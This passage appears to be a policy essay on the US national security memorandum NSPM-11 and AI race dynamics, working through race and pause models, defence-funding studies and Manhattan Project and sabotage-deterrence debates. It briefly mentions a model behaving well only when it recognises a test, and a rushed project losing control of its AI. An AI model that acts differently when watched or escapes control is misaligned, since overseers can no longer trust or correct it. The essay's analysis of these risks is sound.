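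Steerability is still necessary for most other kinds of safety. If an agent pursues a high score instead of what its operators intended, they have failed to steer it. The definition also covers "internal behavior", so correct answers are not enough. A model that behaved well only because it had recognised a test would not meet it. Researchers who worry about loss of control want to solve the same problem.

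Other parts of the memorandum limit the objectives by requiring systems to operate within the law and research to serve "mission requirements, including constitutional protections". These limits may be hard to enforce. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the language on civil liberties strong but finds no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum refers to the rights of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

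AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* records that the memorandum NSPM-11 replaced had "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" in its full title. The public text of NSPM-11 does not use the word "safety". The loss of the earlier memorandum's list of banned uses matters more than the change in wording, because such a list can forbid an objective that a steerable system would otherwise carry out.

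A soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. NSPM-11 sets no equivalent duty for AI, and a supplier that insists on its own limits may lose its contracts, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. There is a reasonable case for leaving refusal to people, since a model might refuse a lawful order by mistake, and a commander would see a model that overrides its operators as already out of control. But if the model always obeys, the public's protection depends on the people who give it orders.

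### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition could make AI developers less careful. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

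A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. Both begin with complete safety. The second team can overtake by cutting its safety by slightly more than *D*, and the leader then has to make a cut of its own to get back in front. To find where this stops, compare the second team's choices when the leader's safety is *s*:

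- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the second team. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, its own safety has to be just below *s* − *D*. Its success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is just below *s* − *D*.

The second team gains by overtaking while *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The cuts therefore stop when the leader's safety has fallen to *D*/*e*, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least *e*, the second team never gains by overtaking and the leader can stay completely safe.

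| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the second team has no reason to overtake once the risk of disaster reaches 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance of avoiding it. The team expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes. Doubling the lead reduces the risk from 0.6 to 0.2. But if the leader gains that lead through a military programme that makes its rival twice as afraid of losing, enmity rises to 1 and the risk returns to 0.6, so the funding has not improved safety. With the original lead, reducing enmity to 0.2 would remove the risk.

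The race may not benefit the leader. In the first row, its expected payoff at the end of the race is 0.4. If it had kept complete safety and let its rival win, the rival would have needed to cut its safety only to just under 0.8. The leader's expected payoff would have been almost the same, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster would have been about 0.2. Racing does benefit the leader when its lead is larger, but the example shows that a country's interest in winning and the public's interest in avoiding disaster can be quite different.

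Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capability varies twice as widely as safety, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, one-third when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each knows both. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know both capabilities can be safer than teams that each know only their own.

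NSPM-11 directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI. Accurate intelligence could make a close race more dangerous, but so could a false alarm. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 that wrongly thinks its rival has cut safety to 0.1 will cut its own to 0.3 to stay ahead.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats each country as a single team with one finishing line. In the United States, however, companies build the AI models and the Pentagon is a customer that can set conditions. AI systems also arrive in a long series, so a developer can learn from a small accident before causing a large one. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but an army may win with a slightly later system that works. Armstrong and colleagues themselves mention that teams could be unsure of one another's capabilities or feel different degrees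 of enmity.

That model gives competitors no option to stop, and when enmity is at its maximum, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its work as safe as possible.

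In a simplified model, two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, so each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer always finishes first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of winning the prize. It therefore expects 0.85 minus 15% of the cost of a catastrophe. Racing alone is worse than pausing if a catastrophe would cost more than about 2.3 times the value of the prize (0.35 ÷ 0.15).

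If the loser would still get half the benefit, a joint pause is worth 0.75 to each state and the threshold falls to about 0.7, which makes a pause much easier to justify. But in both versions, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so each needs some confidence that the other will pause.

Defence policy can affect how much a country expects to lose by coming second in AI. In NSPM-11, the White House promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. An official in Beijing who believed this would have more reason to race than one who expected to share the benefits. Foreign governments read such promises even when a government makes them mainly for its own voters.

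Roussel and colleagues do not show that either government would agree to pause. They cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs of growing concern, but these are weak evidence of what officials believe. Two of them, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They estimated the 15% risk from surveys, and a government that put the risk at 1% would reach a very different answer.

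### Does defence research attract private research?

Economists have measured how defence research affects private research, but not how it affects safety. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether public money replaces research that companies would have paid for or encourages them to do more. It covers 26 industries in developed countries over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015.

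A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing. The economists therefore used changes in national defence research spending that had little to do with any industry's prospects, such as the American increase after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such changes affect aerospace far more than textiles, so the economists used each industry's usual share of defence research to predict how much of the money it would receive. They then checked whether private research rose in the industries where they had predicted a rise in public funding.

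Economists found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money on research. In American aerospace, the estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in another $1.9 billion from companies. Research money in one country also increased private research in the same industry abroad. The economists did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, which they caution might do as well or better.

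These results cannot be applied directly to AI. In 2024, private investment in American AI companies was about 28 times federal spending on AI research. If a 10% increase in federal spending raised private investment by 5%, each extra federal dollar would attract an implausible $14 or so, compared with about 64 cents in aerospace. AI investors mostly respond to the prospect of commercial profit, so a modest change in a research budget probably has much less influence on them.

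The effect may be larger in safety research, where private spending is smaller, but it could also be reversed. Moretti and colleagues explain that public money displaces private research when specialists are scarce. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of interpretability work, a new defence programme may just hire them away from companies and civilian laboratories. The effect on the race is also uncertain, because research meant to widen a lead may speed up both sides and leave the gap unchanged if knowledge spreads to a rival. The study's international data did not include China, so it does not resolve this question.

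### Air Force awards and who sets the problem

How a defence agency spends its money may matter as much as the amount. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje et al., 2024) compared two kinds of small research award from the US Air Force. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

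The study works somewhat like an experiment. Three evaluators scored each application separately, and the cut-off for an award depended on the available money. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the award. The main comparison covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before.

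Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later defence contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points. This is a large effect, since only about one company in six got such a contract. Winning an open award also raised the chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points and attracted venture capital. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, though they were worth about $150,000 each and open awards only $50,000. They seemed mainly to help companies win more small research awards.

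The margin of error is wide, and co-author Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force. But open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, so the result is not due only to attracting different applicants. Within the conventional programme, awards on broader topics led to more patents than awards on narrower ones.

The study is hard to apply to safety work because it measures success by contracts and patents. These show that the military wanted a product or that a company wanted to protect an idea, but not that a system is reliable, let alone safe for the public. The companies also did small, unclassified projects in many fields, and none was building a frontier model with Pentagon money.

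An open competition also works best when a company already has something to sell. Few companies would propose a method for showing that their own product is dangerous, so a funder who wants such a method will probably have to ask for it. Howell and colleagues' results suggest naming the problem and leaving the method open, which is roughly what AI Forge does.

### When better assurance leads to faster deployment

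Supporters of AI Forge want its research both to make AI safer and to speed up its use. These aims can conflict. Suppose commanders use a planning tool on 1,000 missions a year, and it makes a serious error on one mission in 1,000. Researchers improve the tool until the rate falls to one in 10,000. Commanders then trust it enough to use it on 50,000 missions a year, and serious errors rise from one a year to five.

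However, if commanders would have used the old version on 50,000 missions anyway, it would have made about 50 errors, and the research prevented 45 of them. Assurance research is therefore most clearly beneficial when the military would deploy the system regardless. When a lack of evidence is all that prevents deployment, research that supplies the evidence also causes any harm the system then does.

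The Pentagon's impatience with obstacles is bad for safety in other ways, but it strengthens the case for this research. Officials who can waive a test are less likely to wait years for a perfect one, so they may use only tests that are quick as well as good. The case is weaker for weapons that commanders still hesitate to use without human approval, because better evidence might remove that hesitation.

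A count of errors also leaves out the benefits. A planning tool might prevent more deaths than it causes, including civilian deaths, if it replaces tired staff who make more mistakes. And faster deployment could be bad even without errors if the public objects to the system's purpose, as with mass surveillance.

Safety methods that slow development less could also make a race safer. In the race model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If research halves that reduction for both teams, the effect is the same as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If only the leader has the method, it can be completely safe, because its rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake and would rather stay behind.

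This gives a defence agency an argument for keeping safety methods secret, but doing so is risky. The agency cannot be certain that its own country will stay ahead, and if a rival finishes first, everyone will want that rival to have had the best safety methods available. Secrecy would also deny these methods to hospitals and power companies, which are not competing for AI leadership.

### A Manhattan Project or a threat of sabotage

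The most ambitious proposal for defence money came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. The United States has not set up such a programme. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a large government AI programme, which NSPM-11 extends to national security, but it applies AI to other problems rather than racing to build superintelligence.

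A single national project could improve safety because American companies would no longer race each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for this reason. In their model, when nobody knows any team's capability, enmity between teams is at its maximum, and capability varies no more widely than safety, the risk of disaster is 83% with six teams and 50% with two. The government could also make every laboratory follow the same precautions. But a secret project would be harder for outsiders to check, and there would be no competitor to expose a mistake in its approach.

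*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for an American project to build superintelligence also count against it. Supporters of the project believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both beliefs are true, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, perhaps by force. A rushed project might also lose control of its AI, and a successful one would put enough power in a few hands to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

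Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme to win such a race could start one. Supporters of a programme can answer that China might hide its own effort, and that the United States would struggle to catch up if it started late. The public evidence on Chinese military AI is too thin to rule out a hidden effort.

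In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage it. A rival might begin by hacking the computers that train the model and, if that failed, attack the data centre itself. They think fear of sabotage could discourage every country from seeking sole control of superintelligence, and they want governments to make this deterrence more stable.

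Deterrence of this kind would be harder to maintain than nuclear deterrence. AI improves gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is a definite event, so a government might not know that its rival was close to superintelligence until it was too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They admit that a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

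In the race model, a larger lead makes the leader safer because its rival has less hope of catching up, whereas under the deterrence proposal a large lead provokes an attack. If the United States spends heavily to get far ahead, it therefore has to know whether its rival would give up or strike, and it cannot learn this from the equations or the spending studies.

The Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal could make sabotage of AI projects more likely to escalate into war. Hardened data centres at several sites would be harder to sabotage, so a rival might have to use more force. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would also use these data centres for their ordinary work. If China attacked one to stop a training run, American commanders could lose systems they needed to understand what was happening, and might take the attack for the start of a war.

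Defence agencies could instead fund ways to verify how much computing power a rival is using to train AI, and for what purpose. Companies have little commercial reason to develop such methods, so this would fit Marge's argument for public funding well. But the methods would be most useful as part of an agreement. Without one, each side would learn how close the other was, and in the race model this can make both take more risks.
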